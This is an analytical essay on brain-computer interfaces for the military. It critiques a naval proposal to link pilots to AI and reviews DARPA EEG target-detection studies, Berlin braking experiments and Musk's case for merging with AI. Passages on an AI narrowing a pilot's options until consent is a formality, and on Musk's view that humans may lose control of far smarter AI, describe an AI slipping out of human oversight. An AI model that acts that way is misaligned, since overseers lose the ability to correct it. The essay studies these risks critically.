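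The essay cites the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that builds up before a self-initiated movement, as evidence that a machine can act on a decision. It claims that interfaces can already translate this signal, and gives the example of a prosthetic arm that a paralysed patient could move and feel through electrodes on the brain. But the patient was trying to move the arm, so the example doesn't show that an interface can recognise a decision before the person acts on it, let alone tell a decision to fire from the thought of firing.

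The essay extends its argument from pilots to the whole force. Once one person had learned to fly an F-35, others could download the skill, and reservists could live as civilians until the military called them up and loaded their training. The essay projects savings of roughly $30 billion a year by assuming that interfaces would cut 10 per cent from the Pentagon's budgets for personnel ($135 billion) and for operations and maintenance ($197 billion). It does not justify the 10 per cent figure or estimate the cost of the interfaces.

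The idea of downloading skills had a little research behind it. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s Push to Program Soldiers’ Brains* describes an experiment, published in 2013, in which researchers implanted 16 wires in the brain of each of 11 rats. Some rats learned a complicated way to get a drop of water. The researchers recorded those rats' firing patterns and played them into the brains of rats that had learned only a simple version. Geoff Ling, a DARPA official, claimed that this cut the learning time from eight weeks to seconds, but many researchers doubted that it could be so easy. Later experiments improved people's recall by playing back recordings of their own brain activity, which is much less than giving a recruit someone else's ability to fly. Doug Weber, a former DARPA programme manager, told Defense One that the brain spreads information too widely for that kind of transfer to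 be possible soon.

### What remains of the pilot's decision

The author insists that "humans should not give responsibility for decisions to AI," but the rest of the plan leaves little for the human to decide.

Suppose a missile warning sounds. The AI considers dozens of responses and offers the pilot three: turn hard and release flares, dive, or fire at the launcher. It gives a forecast for each and marks the third as best. The pilot chooses, but the AI has already decided which options to show and what to predict for each, and the pilot can't check any of it in half a second.

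If the pilot leaned towards firing, the interface would detect this and release the weapon. In an ordinary cockpit, the pilot would still have to reach for the trigger, and could stop if they noticed in that time that the launcher was beside a hospital. That interval is the pilot's last chance to change their mind, though the essay treats it as wasted time.

The author's rule that people decide and AI doesn't also becomes harder to apply as the merger becomes more complete, because the rule is only useful if someone can tell the two apart. The essay describes a "symbiotic mind" working out the consequences of each action, and the author looks forward to units that pool their perspectives in a collective consciousness supported by AI. If a member of such a unit opened fire, it could be unclear whose judgement that was. The author still wants individuals to make decisions, informed by the collective,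 but doesn't explain how they would distinguish their own conclusions from those that arrived through the interface.

The essay mentions spoofing, interception and "brain control" as risks that arise if the interface becomes a "two-way street", and it calls for a Pentagon authority to oversee them. But the plan requires a two-way interface from the start, since a pilot can't see through an aircraft's sensor unless the interface writes to the pilot's brain.

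There is a good reply to much of this criticism. A ship's captain still decides when the staff prepares three options and recommends one, as long as the captain can reject all three or ask for a fourth, and knows from experience when the staff tends to be wrong. A pilot could work with an AI adviser in the same way. The essay's clearest example of acting early is steering. An aircraft that begins to bank too soon can level out again, but a missile launch can't be undone. Engineers could therefore let early brain signals steer the aircraft and require a separate, deliberate command for weapons.

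The author could also object to the comparison with an unhurried pilot. Officials at the 2017 conference that Breaking Defense covered saw the alternative as letting the AI act without human control. If they were right, a pilot who catches one bad recommendation in twenty still prevents a mistake that the AI would have made on its own.

This defence is sound wherever the pilot has at least a moment to refuse, but in a faster fight the pilot's consent would be a formality. It also removes much of the tactical advantage claimed in the essay, because requiring a deliberate command before firing restores some of the delay that the interface was supposed to remove. The interface would therefore save the most time in flying the aircraft, where human authority matters least.

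### What Musk says a merger is for

At a conference in 2016, before the essay appeared, Musk said that people were already cyborgs and could become AI's pets, and he presented merging with digital intelligence as the solution, as Ricker reported in *Elon Musk*. In a later interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that Neuralink, which then had about 85 engineers, aspired in the long term to "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence." He warned that humans might end up like the other primates, which people have confined to zoos and small patches of jungle.

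Musk and the naval author agree most closely about the bottleneck between the brain and computers. According to muskwiki's *Merging with AI*, a page on an unofficial fan site, Musk said in 2024 that computers and phones already form a "tertiary compute layer" on top of the brain's own layers. An implant would replace the slow keyboard and screen that connect the brain to that layer. The naval author likewise describes the touch screen as the choke point between the cortex and AI.

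By 2026 Musk was linking the slowness of human communication to alignment, the problem of getting AI to act in line with human aims. In an interview with Chinese state television on 23 September, reported in 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he argued that even a friendly AI would find people far too slow. He said people communicate at about 100 bits per second at most and computers at trillions, and compared an AI dealing with people to a person talking to a tree. He thought speeding up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines, but conceded that present implants fall far short of the connection he has in mind.

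This claim is more modest than the naval essay's. Faster communication could help an AI understand what people want, which would be valuable if the AI's goal were already to serve them, but it would not let people compel an AI that had other goals. Even with an implant that made them a thousand times faster, a person would communicate at 100,000 bits per second, ten million times slower than a machine running at a trillion.

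Musk himself has come to doubt that humans can keep control of AI. In an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he considered a world with a million times more digital than biological intelligence. The interview took place on 6 August 2026 and aired on 20 October, according to HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* quotes him as saying, "It's hard to imagine humans being in control in that scenario." He added that he hoped AI would be nice to us, which Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* treats as a joke. To reduce the danger, he suggested building AI that seeks the truth and stays curious, and putting fewer dystopian stories online for it to learn from.

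A supporter of merging could answer that the million-to-one figure is based on people staying separate from the machines, and that some of the digital intelligence would be theirs if they merged. Even if that is right, the biological part of a merged person would be a tiny share of the whole, and it is unclear why that part would give the orders.

Musk hasn't given up on the technology. In posts in late October, he predicted that Neuralink's implant would eventually transfer information faster than speech or typing, according to NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact*. He described his wider hopes most recently in a podcast on 1 December 2026. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* reports that he wants both humanity and AI to flourish, and that he thinks a pro-human digital intelligence could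 help people do so. That future depends on the AI being pro-human, whether or not anyone has an implant.

### The military and merger arguments compared

The naval essay names two threats, an enemy who acts first and AI itself, but deals with only the first. Nearly all its tactical reasoning concerns that enemy, against whom a faster pilot would be useful even if AI had never existed. The danger from AI appears in the opening question and again in the passage on Musk. His argument is about AI from the start, and he would have reason to worry even if there were no enemies. The case about Boyd's loop would be just as strong without that passage. But the tactical case gives almost no support to the claim that merging with AI would keep it under human control, since quicker steering doesn't stop an autonomous weapon from choosing the wrong target. Connecting AI directly to the brain also seems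 a strange precaution for someone who distrusts it.

They also differ on who should have the interface. Musk told Axios that he wanted to democratise intelligence so that nobody would monopolise it. The essay proposes interfaces for service members, eventually including every recruit, in the hope that they will bring the United States "tactical supremacy". An armed force that achieved this would have something close to the monopoly that Musk said he wanted to prevent. Civilians might be safer from foreign enemies, but they would have no more say over AI than before, and less power relative to their own army.

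For now, the people with Neuralink's implants are patients. Vance's *The Merge*, a profile of the company's first recipient, explains that Silicon Valley uses "the merge" to mean the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. The recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and received his implant in January 2024. Electrodes in his motor cortex read his brain activity so that he can move a cursor, which lets him play games, send messages and use the web again. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reports that Musk still speaks of "superhuman cybernetic abilities", though the examples that circulated with the remark were restoring speech, sight and the ability to walk.

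The naval essay proposes that AI advise while a person orders each action, but Neuralink's latest prototype lets the AI choose the actions once the person has set a goal. The Russian technology site ixbt describes a home test in *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). A man with ALS, which has taken away his speech and movement, can silently say "Hey, Neuralink" and describe a task. Grok, an AI agent from Musk's AI company, then takes over the computer's operating system and carries out the task, as it would for anyone who typed the same request.

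That is a great help to someone who can't type. The user also has to address the system deliberately before it does anything, a safeguard the essay's pilot lacks. But the implant only transmits the request and doesn't give the user a better view of what Grok does next. If this is an early form of the merger, control still depends on how well the AI behaves after it receives the request.

The essay defines success as winning fights and saving money. Both are measurable, but an armed force could achieve both while its people decided less and less. If AI picked the options and pilots nearly always accepted its first choice, the Pentagon might record faster kills and call the interface a success. Musk's standard is that humanity should flourish alongside AI and not end up like the chimpanzees. That better describes what is at stake, but no trial of an implant could show that the device had met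 it.

### How far officials go

At the 2017 conference, Christensen spoke of keeping "humans on the loop" with some input in decisions. The naval author gives humans more authority, reserving the decision itself for a person. Justin Sanchez, then head of DARPA's biological technologies office, imagined mapping a pilot's brain signals onto an aircraft's flaps and tail, but admitted that nobody had explored this in much depth.

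Some DARPA officials have sounded at least as ambitious as the essay about enhancing soldiers. The agency's early work included research into "man-computer symbiosis", according to Defense One, and in 2015 a programme manager described its mission as freeing the mind "from the limitations of even healthy bodies". Sanchez thought it would be possible to give one person's neural code to another. Emondi's case for N3 was more restrained, and he didn't suggest that commanders needed a headset to avoid being enslaved by AI.

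Other officers have argued for the technology in their own names. Moore, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, made a case for its strategic value in a 2013 paper for the Air War College. Lieutenant Commander Mark Wess wrote in *Proceedings* in May 2023 that no emerging technology was potentially more important to the military, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. But that October, Executive Gov (2023) relayed the newspaper's report that the Pentagon had urged caution about devices that connect directly to the brain's electrical signals.

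## Detecting targets from brain responses before the viewer reports them

In the naval essay, an aircraft would act on a pilot's choice before the pilot's hand moved. DARPA had been funding a narrower version since about 2005, in which software detects the brain's response to seeing a target and flags the image without waiting for the viewer to report it.

The work began with satellite photographs. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Research and Technology* (2005) invited proposals for a programme called Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts. Analysts could review only a fraction of their imagery in time for it to be useful, and DARPA thought that target-finding software had failed to match the speed, flexibility and accuracy of human vision. It hoped that reading analysts' brain signals would let them review images several times faster. According to *Mind Meld for Sat Sort* (2005), programme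 manager Amy Kruse told a conference that an analyst's brain registers a discovery "long before" the analyst is aware of it, and can signal it three times faster than the analyst can respond.

The analysts had too many pictures, but they did not yet need to work at machine speed, because a missile site in a photograph did not require a response within half a second.

### How rapid image presentation works

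Rapid serial visual presentation means showing images one after another in the same place on a screen, several per second. Suppose an analyst wants to find surface-to-air missile sites in a satellite photograph of 200 square kilometres. Software cuts the photograph into small tiles and flashes them at the analyst, perhaps ten a second, while an EEG cap records brain activity. Most tiles show fields and roads. When a missile site appears, the analyst's brain usually produces a P300, a response to something rare and relevant. The software logs when each tile appears, so it can match the response to the tile.

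The response is hard to find because it is so small. *Rapid image analysis using neural signals* (Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2008) puts it at roughly 1 to 10 microvolts, against 10 to 100 for the brain's background activity, and a blink can hide it completely. Researchers traditionally showed the same thing many times and averaged the recordings to cancel out the background. That would defeat the purpose here, because the analyst would have to look at every tile repeatedly. Newer methods need only one showing because they combine the signals from many electrodes.

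Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues (2010), in *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor*, describe one of these methods. Their software takes the second of EEG that follows each image, from 64 electrodes, and divides it into windows of 100 milliseconds. It then calculates

window score = sum of (electrode weight × voltage at that electrode)

image score = sum of (window weight × window score).

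A high score means the recording resembles those that followed known targets. To set the weights, the researchers first show the viewer 25 to 35 blocks of images with planted targets. The software can also use signals other than the P300. In an earlier study of satellite images, Mathan's team found that the recordings for tiles with boats and ships began to differ from the rest after about 150 milliseconds.

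Finally, the software ranks the tiles by score or marks the promising places on the original photograph, and the analyst goes back to examine them closely.

Because this method uses the whole second after an image, it can't flag a target before that second is up, and a quick key press may well be faster. The method saves time by letting the viewer get through more images, since several go by while the software is still collecting data on an earlier one. The timing of key presses varies, so at ten images a second it is often unclear which image the viewer meant. Mathan and colleagues note that key presses still work better than EEG for some people.

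### Tests with image analysts

DARPA paid for a test in which Mathan and colleagues asked seven military image analysts, all experienced with many kinds of imagery, to find missile sites in satellite photographs in two ways. In one, the analysts panned and zoomed around the photograph with ordinary mapping software for as long as they liked. In the other, they watched tiles flash past in five-second bursts, mostly at ten a second, and pressed a key when they saw a target. The system then combined the EEG with the key presses, giving the EEG twice the weight.

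| | Ordinary search | Rapid presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered per second | 0.15 sq km | 0.86 sq km |
| Targets found | 87% | 96% |
| False positives, average | 0.8 | 3.9 |

The analysts worked almost six times faster with rapid presentation. The differences in targets found and in false positives were not statistically significant, but seven people are too few to conclude much from that. Besides using EEG, the rapid condition cut the photograph into tiles and flashed them, and the key presses helped too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the EEG.

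Sajda and colleagues, also funded by DARPA, first had image-recognition software search a large satellite photograph for missile sites and select the 40 highest-scoring tiles. They mixed these with 760 other tiles and showed them to five people at five a second. Combining the EEG scores with the software's scores roughly halved the number of false positives. The participants then used the resulting ranked list to search the photograph, and found targets about four times as fast as without help. The drop in false positives is better evidence for the EEG, since the fourfold gain also includes the software's contribution.

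The method can miss some targets. In *Through a Scanner Quickly* (2015), researchers at Sandia, a US national laboratory, showed professional airport screeners X-rays of bags at ten images a second. Threats that looked typical reliably produced a P300, but atypical ones did not. This is a problem for anyone searching for a weapon that an enemy has disguised.

People also tend to miss a target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after another one. *Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, describes this effect, called the attentional blink. At ten images a second, that window covers the second to fifth images after a target. Two missile launchers parked next to each other could easily fall on neighbouring tiles. Showing the tiles twice in different orders would help, but it would double the viewing time.

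### The threat warning system

In 2008, DARPA applied the same idea outside the office with the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, designed for troops who have to scan a wide area by eye. In its announcement of the results, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), the agency said that soldiers with binoculars, cameras and portable radars missed at least 47 per cent of threats.

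The system consisted of a 120-megapixel camera on a tripod with a 120-degree view, software that flagged anything suspicious, and an EEG cap. The person wearing the cap viewed the flagged images, rather than the landscape itself, at about ten a second, and a computer used their brain signals to determine which ones mattered.

The camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour, because a passing bird or a swaying branch could set them off. Adding the person reduced this to 5. The system recognised 91 per cent of targets, or 100 per cent with a commercial radar added. DARPA tested it in desert, tropical and open terrain and planned to pass it to the Army's Night Vision Lab.

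These results would be remarkable, but the announcement omits much of what a reader needs to judge them, including the number of people who wore the cap. It compares the five false alarms with "2,304 target events per hour", or one event every 1.6 seconds. MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) gives false-alarm rates of 35 per cent for the software and 0.2 per cent with the person, which match 810 and 5 divided by 2,304. So the 2,304 events probably include everything the software flagged, and the number of real threats among them is unknown. Events also came much more often than they would for a sentry on duty, who may see nothing all night.

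The magazine also reports that a participant reviewed recorded footage from military test sites, which is easier than standing guard. Devi Parikh, a computer scientist outside the project, told the magazine that the system used human vision "without having the humans do any 'work'". But the wearer does have to pay attention, and people's minds wander or go blank during long, dull watches. *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*, from December 2025, found that the later part of the P300 shrank when people's minds wandered and seemed to be missing when their minds went blank.

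The more basic problem is that DARPA's published figures compare software alone with software plus a person wearing an EEG cap. A person pressing a button might also have rejected most of the birds and branches. Without that comparison, the drop in false alarms from 810 to 5 shows that adding a person helps, but not whether the EEG cap contributes.

The project did collect some data that could help to settle this. In *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface*, Waytowich, Lawhern and colleagues (2016), from the US Army Research Laboratory and its partners, reused EEG from 15 of the project's participants, who also pressed a button whenever a half-second clip showed a person or a vehicle. But their paper is about avoiding calibration, which most interfaces need for each new user and session. The researchers combined classifiers trained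 on other people and did better than earlier methods that skipped calibration.

### Ten targets in 10,000 images

Suppose that 10,000 images contain 10 targets. The system has a hit rate of 90 per cent, meaning that it flags nine targets in ten, and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flags one in twenty of the other images. Then

correct flags = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false flags = 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5.

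That makes about 508 flags. Only 9 of them, fewer than 2 per cent, are right, even though the system catches nine targets out of ten.

The example's invented rates are optimistic for EEG. Sajda and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the signal by measuring how often a random target scored higher than a random non-target. The result was 91 per cent for their best method and 76 per cent for the one simple enough for live use. A system with the example's rates would normally reach at least 92 per cent.

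Finding 9 targets among 508 flagged images is still a good result for sorting. At ten images a second, the analyst sees all 10,000 in about 17 minutes. If each flagged image takes five seconds to check, that adds another 42 minutes. Checking every image at that pace would take nearly 14 hours. The analyst misses one target in ten, but might otherwise never have looked at most of the images.

If the same flags triggered a weapon, it would attack about 500 things that weren't targets and 9 that were, or about 55 mistakes for each correct attack. Even at the threat warning system's false alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, there would be about 20 false flags and 9 real ones.

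Experiments understate the problem because they contain so many targets. In the threat warning data that Waytowich and colleagues used, one clip in ten showed a target. Barngrover et al. (2013), in *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects*, kept targets at 4 per cent and warned that this proportion could not be guaranteed in a real mission. The table applies the same hit rate and false-alarm rate to both experiments and the original example.

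| Targets in 10,000 images | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 400 | 360 | 480 | 43% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

A second viewer would help. If the system kept only the images that both viewers' brains responded to, it would have about 8 correct flags and 25 false ones, provided the two viewers made their mistakes independently. They often wouldn't, since a water tower that looks like a missile will fool both.

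Software can help more by narrowing the set of images first, as in the experiment with the 40 best guesses. If it discarded 9,900 of the empty images and kept all ten targets, the EEG stage would correctly flag 9 targets and falsely flag only 4 or 5 empty images. In practice there would be more false flags, because the remaining empty images would be the ones that look most like targets. With this approach, though, the software does nearly all the filtering, which raises the question of what the person still contributes.

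### Whether software still needs the viewer

In 2005, DARPA said that people saw better than computers. In 2010, Sajda and colleagues still thought that general-purpose computer vision was years, if not decades, away.

Results were more mixed soon afterwards for sonar images of the seabed. Barngrover et al. had software look for possible mines using simple patterns of light and dark, then showed its selections to people wearing EEG caps. The combination beat the software alone for some people but did worse for others, so adding one person's EEG was not a reliable improvement even over the software of the time. The best results came from feeding the software's measurements and several people's EEG scores into a further classifier.

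Since that experiment, deep neural networks, which learn for themselves what to look for, have largely replaced the kind of hand-designed patterns it used for image recognition. DARPA's 2005 premise therefore needs fresh evidence. The right test would compare current software alone, software and a person with a button, and software and a person with an EEG cap on the same military images. None of the experiments described here does this, so they can't establish whether software alone now does the job as well. Armed forces have meanwhile used AI to find targets without reading anyone's brain, as US Central Command did in Iran, but this doesn't prove that the AI is accurate.

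Researchers still use rapid presentation, though recent examples have little to do with finding missile sites. In *EEGFaceSem* (2026), a public dataset for modelling how people see images, participants watched two images a second and mentally noted those with a given attribute, without pressing a button. Their averaged recordings show a clear P300 from 250 to 600 milliseconds after a target appeared. But 20 of every 70 images were targets, a far higher share than an analyst can expect.

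Fernández-Rodríguez, Velasco-Álvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of video background and stimulus transparency in a visual ERP-based BCI*, work on communication for people who can't control their muscles or eyes. Better software is much less likely to replace brain responses in this use than in target detection. Software can find a missile site without the analyst because the site is there whoever looks at it, but only the patient's brain can reveal which letter the patient wants.

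### Whether the P300 marks awareness

In its 2012 announcement, DARPA claimed that the brain can detect a movement and produce a P300 response even when the person isn't consciously aware of it. If that is right, the system may flag things its wearer never knew they had seen, and it would be strange to call such a flag the wearer's judgement.

Scientists have argued for years about whether the P3b, the later part of the P300, accompanies awareness. A 2007 experiment, described in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, supports the view that it does. The researchers flashed a target, then a second image that made the target hard to see. When the gap was 50 milliseconds, people saw the target on some trials and missed it on others, although the display was identical. The EEG was the same at first, but from about 300 milliseconds it rose higher on trials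 where people saw the target.

The 2014 lie-detection study *Countering Countermeasures* is closer to the military method because it showed items so quickly that people barely perceived most of them. The large P300 for the item that mattered seemed to reflect people becoming aware of that item.

Other researchers think the P3b instead reflects what people do with something after they have perceived it. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* explains that people in these experiments usually have to report what they see, which mixes the brain activity behind awareness with the activity behind the report. *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, from 2022, removed the need to report and found that the P3b did not change with how strongly people consciously perceived the stimulus. *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity*, a 2025 experiment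 on touch, links the P3b to whether a stimulus matters for the task.

The dispute continues. In April 2026, *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* presented the P3b as a possible general marker of conscious access. That October, *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* challenged the idea that the P3b marks the higher levels of conscious perception.

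Neither position gives DARPA's claim much support. If the P3b marks awareness, the wearer has consciously noticed whatever the system flags. If it marks relevance, it might in principle occur without awareness, but the finding that people can see something without producing a P3b doesn't show that they produce one for things they haven't seen. Sajda and colleagues, whose work DARPA funded, assumed that their participants consciously processed every detection and said they had "no evidence" that the signals were unconscious. Kruse's argument about speed requires only that the brain respond before the person can press a key, which may still be the case.

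### Noticing a target and deciding to fire

Even if the P300 showed that a person was aware of something, it would not show that they had decided anything about it. A sentry might see a man with a long object on his shoulder and produce a P300 a few hundred milliseconds later. The object could be a rocket launcher or a camera tripod, and the man could be an enemy, a journalist or someone trying to surrender. The sentry works this out over the next few seconds, after the signal that the software reads. Brain activity that builds up before a movement is at least connected to something the person is about to do, while the P300 only follows something they saw.

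The software also reveals very little about what the person noticed. Sajda and colleagues train theirs to separate interesting images from uninteresting ones, and the training images don't even need to resemble the ones the analyst will search. In their example, a user's brain picks out images of soldiers, but also a man with an odd hairstyle. A viewer who sees an image for a twentieth of a second may be able to tell that it showed a car, but not which model. This matters for weapons because the decision to fire can depend on whether it is a particular car.

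HRL Laboratories' *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System* quotes the contractor's programme manager as saying that the system uses the operator's "brain-in-the-loop". The description is accurate, but a brain in the loop does less than a human in the loop, who, under the Pentagon's definition, selects the target.

Still, some judgement goes into the signal. Someone chose what to look for, and the analyst has spent years learning what a missile site looks like. Experts in many fields recognise things at a glance and only later explain how. A doctor may see that an X-ray is abnormal before knowing what is wrong. But the doctor then looks again, and nobody would want surgery to begin before that second look.

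The best defence of the analysts' systems is also that a person looks again at what the system flags. Mathan and colleagues have the analyst zoom in on each marked place, and Sajda and colleagues include a separate step for final confirmation. SIGNAL Magazine's *Seeing is Retrieving* likewise describes DARPA's programme for analysts, which was then within months of completing its last phase, as a way to select images for further review. If a person examines every flag for as long as necessary, it hardly matters whether the first response was conscious or counted as a judgement. The preservation premise holds for those images because the person judges them later.

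The analyst never goes back to the unflagged images, so the brain's quick response alone decides how they are classified. In the example there are about 9,490 of these, and one contains a target. Relying on that response is acceptable if nobody would otherwise look at the images, but not if a commander takes an absence of flags to mean that an area is clear. The missed targets may also be the important ones, since a disguised weapon is less likely to produce a P300 than an ordinary one.

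Reviewing also takes time, which analysts have but a crew under missile attack may not. If the crew skips the review, the weapon fires based only on a glance, but if they keep it, deciding takes as long as before and the EEG saves only the time needed to point at the target.

A quick glance is enough to justify actions that are easy to undo. The signal could turn a camera towards whatever the sentry noticed, or mark it on a screen for someone else to check, and a mistake would waste a few seconds of attention.

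## Reading the intention to brake or move before the muscles act

When the car in front brakes hard, a driver takes about two thirds of a second to press the brake pedal. The driver's brain reacts well before that, and a research group at the Technical University of Berlin studied whether a car could use the extra time. The group's experiments measured how much time a machine gains by acting on an intention before the body does, and how late a person can still change their mind. The military argument tends to be vague about both.

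### Emergency braking in a simulator

For *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving*, Haufe, Treder and colleagues (2011) asked 18 people in a driving simulator to follow a computer-controlled car at 100 km/h, about 20 metres behind it, on a winding road with oncoming traffic. Every 20 to 40 seconds the lead car braked suddenly, and the driver had to brake at once to avoid hitting it. Each person drove three 45-minute sessions.

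The researchers recorded EEG from 59 places on the scalp, according to TU Berlin's description of the data. They also used electromyography (EMG) to record the electrical activity of muscles in the right leg, and logged the movement of the pedals.

Three overlapping responses appeared in the EEG after the brake lights came on. First, visual areas at the back of the head responded to the flash. A P300 followed as the driver registered that the flash mattered. Finally, activity built up over the middle of the head as the brain prepared to move the leg. To distinguish this pattern from ordinary driving, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted measurements and compares the total with a threshold.

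They then simulated a brake assistant that used EEG and EMG, and it detected emergencies 130 milliseconds earlier than one that relied on the pedals alone. At 100 km/h that shortens the braking distance by 3.66 metres, a little under a fifth of the gap between the cars. The 130 milliseconds are about 20 per cent of the average reaction time, which Benjamin Blankertz, one of the researchers, gave as 660 milliseconds in Scientific American's *Fast Brake*.

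The assistant also used the leg electrodes, so the saving doesn't come from brain signals alone. But EEG reached a given accuracy sooner than EMG, and EMG sooner than the pedals, so brain signals probably contributed a good part of it. In The Engineer's *Drivers’ brain signals could help reduce braking distances*, Haufe explained that the 130 milliseconds are an average over all possible detection thresholds. A carmaker would have to choose one threshold, and a cautious choice would save less time.

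It is also debatable whether the assistant detected an intention to brake. Haufe told MIT Technology Review that none of the brain signals is specific to braking, and that only their combination is specific to sudden emergencies. Every emergency in the simulator called for braking, so the classifier never had to distinguish a driver about to brake from one about to swerve in response to the same danger. It may therefore have learned to recognise a driver reacting to an emergency rather than one intending to brake.

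Blankertz acknowledged to Scientific American that a driver might prepare to brake and then decide at the last moment to steer around the hazard, and that the researchers couldn't tell from the signal when the driver had made the final decision.

### On a test track, and since

Haufe, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Electrophysiology-based detection of emergency braking intention in real-world driving*, repeated the experiment with 20 people in a real car on a closed test track. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), in their review of the group's work, *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, report that the same three responses appeared despite vibration and head movements, which could have spoiled the recordings. In both experiments, adding EEG and EMG to the pedal data improved detection between roughly 200 and 1,000 milliseconds after the brake lights came on.

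The results changed little outside the laboratory, which favours the method. However, the track wasn't much like a public road, because it had no ordinary traffic and the emergencies again came from a car in front that braked on purpose. The 130-millisecond estimate comes from the simulator.

Other researchers have since tried to detect the intention earlier. *Hybrid Systems to Boost EEG-Based Real-Time Action Decoding in Car Driving Scenarios*, a 2021 review, describes simulator experiments in which researchers could distinguish driving off from braking around 320 milliseconds before the movement, with a classification performance of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. Those drivers were waiting for a cue, so their brains could prepare in advance, unlike the brain of a driver surprised by brake lights. The review also describes a system for predicting steering whose developers didn't report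 how long the computing took, so readers can't tell whether the prediction came before the driver turned the wheel.

Brain-controlled vehicles are still being validated in the laboratory, according to *Design and Decoding of a Novel Steering Motor Imagery Paradigm*, a September 2026 paper on interfaces that respond to imagined steering.

The Berlin group's publication list includes five grants for the 2011 braking study, among them "brain@work" and "BFNT", which appears to stand for the Bernstein Focus: Neurotechnology research centre in Berlin. None of the names suggests a military sponsor, though a grant's name doesn't always show who paid for it. The 2017 naval essay brings the work into the military argument by citing the group's review.

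### The readiness potential

The build-up before the driver's leg moved was the readiness potential, the slow signal that the naval essay cites. Neuroscientists have studied it since the 1960s. It appears over the brain's movement areas and can begin more than a second before a spontaneous movement. Researchers had to average 512 left-hand movements to make it visible in the earliest published recording, which *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (Schultze-Kraft, 2016) reproduces.

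A P300 follows an outside event, such as an image appearing on a screen, and the software has a record of when that event happened. A readiness potential can arise without one, as when someone sitting quietly decides to stretch a leg. In that case the software has no starting point and must search the EEG continuously.

The readiness potential gives a second's warning only when the movement has been building up for a second. In the braking experiments, it was the last part of a 660-millisecond reaction. A pilot reacting to a missile warning is in the same position as those drivers, so the long lead time that makes the readiness potential attractive would mostly be missing when the pilot is in the greatest hurry.

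Scientists also disagree about what the early part of the signal means. In a 1983 experiment, Benjamin Libet and colleagues found that it began about 550 milliseconds before a movement, while people reported becoming aware of their intention only about 200 milliseconds before. Some took this to mean that the brain had decided before the person knew. Schultze-Kraft describes a more recent explanation, in which brain activity drifts up and down at random and a movement begins when the drift crosses a threshold. Averaging only the recordings that precede movements would then show a steady rise, even though similar rises often occur without a movement. If that explanation is right, a machine that responds to the early rise will often respond when no movement is coming.

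*Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, from 2021, cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential found before arbitrary choices, such as when to move a finger, doesn't appear before more deliberate ones. Deciding whether to fire on a vehicle is far from arbitrary, so the signal could be missing from the decisions for which people most want a human in charge.

### The naval essay's full second

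According to the essay in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, "no less than one full second" passes between a decision to react and the resulting movement. The author cites the Berlin group's 2016 review for this figure and uses it to show how much time a neural interface could save.

The review doesn't support the essay's claim that at least a second passes between a driver's decision to brake and the driver's movement. Blankertz and colleagues write that the time from the stimulus to an effective slowing of the car can "easily be on the order of 1 s". That interval starts when the brake lights come on and ends when the car has begun to slow down, so it includes seeing the lights, deciding what to do, moving the foot and the response of the vehicle. They add that the driver may have made the decision several hundred milliseconds before the end. The essay also treats a typical figure as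 a minimum.

The group's own measurements contradict the result. Drivers in the simulator took 660 milliseconds on average from the brake lights to the first noticeable movement of the pedal. That included seeing the lights and deciding to brake, so the time from decision to movement must have been shorter.

The review also mentions an interval of about a second between the start of the readiness potential and a spontaneous movement. But the essay is explicitly about reactions, so that figure doesn't support the claim.

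The essay also describes an imagined aircraft that turns before the pilot's fingers have received the signal to move. According to Schultze-Kraft, that signal takes only about 15 milliseconds to travel from the brain's movement area to the hand, and about 25 to the calf. An interface that only replaced the nerves would save so little time that it would hardly be worth wearing. To save more, it has to act while the brain is still preparing the movement, or make the movement unnecessary.

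The measured saving of 130 milliseconds is about an eighth of the one-second saving claimed in the essay. It was a fifth of the driver's reaction time only because the driver had so little to decide, which kept the reaction time short.

This evidence does not refute the essay's other complaint, that a pilot must enter a complicated series of commands after choosing a manoeuvre. A driver in an emergency presses one pedal, so the braking studies do not show how much time an interface might save someone who would otherwise work through menus.

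### A duel between people and a detector

The naval author wants a machine to act on the readiness potential. Some of the same Berlin researchers tested what people can still do once that signal has begun. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2016) had people play a game against a computer that tried to detect when they were preparing to move.

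Each participant sat in front of a screen with one foot next to a pedal. A green light came on, and after two seconds they could press the pedal whenever they liked. They won if they pressed while the light was green. If it turned red, they had to hold still, and they lost if they pressed.

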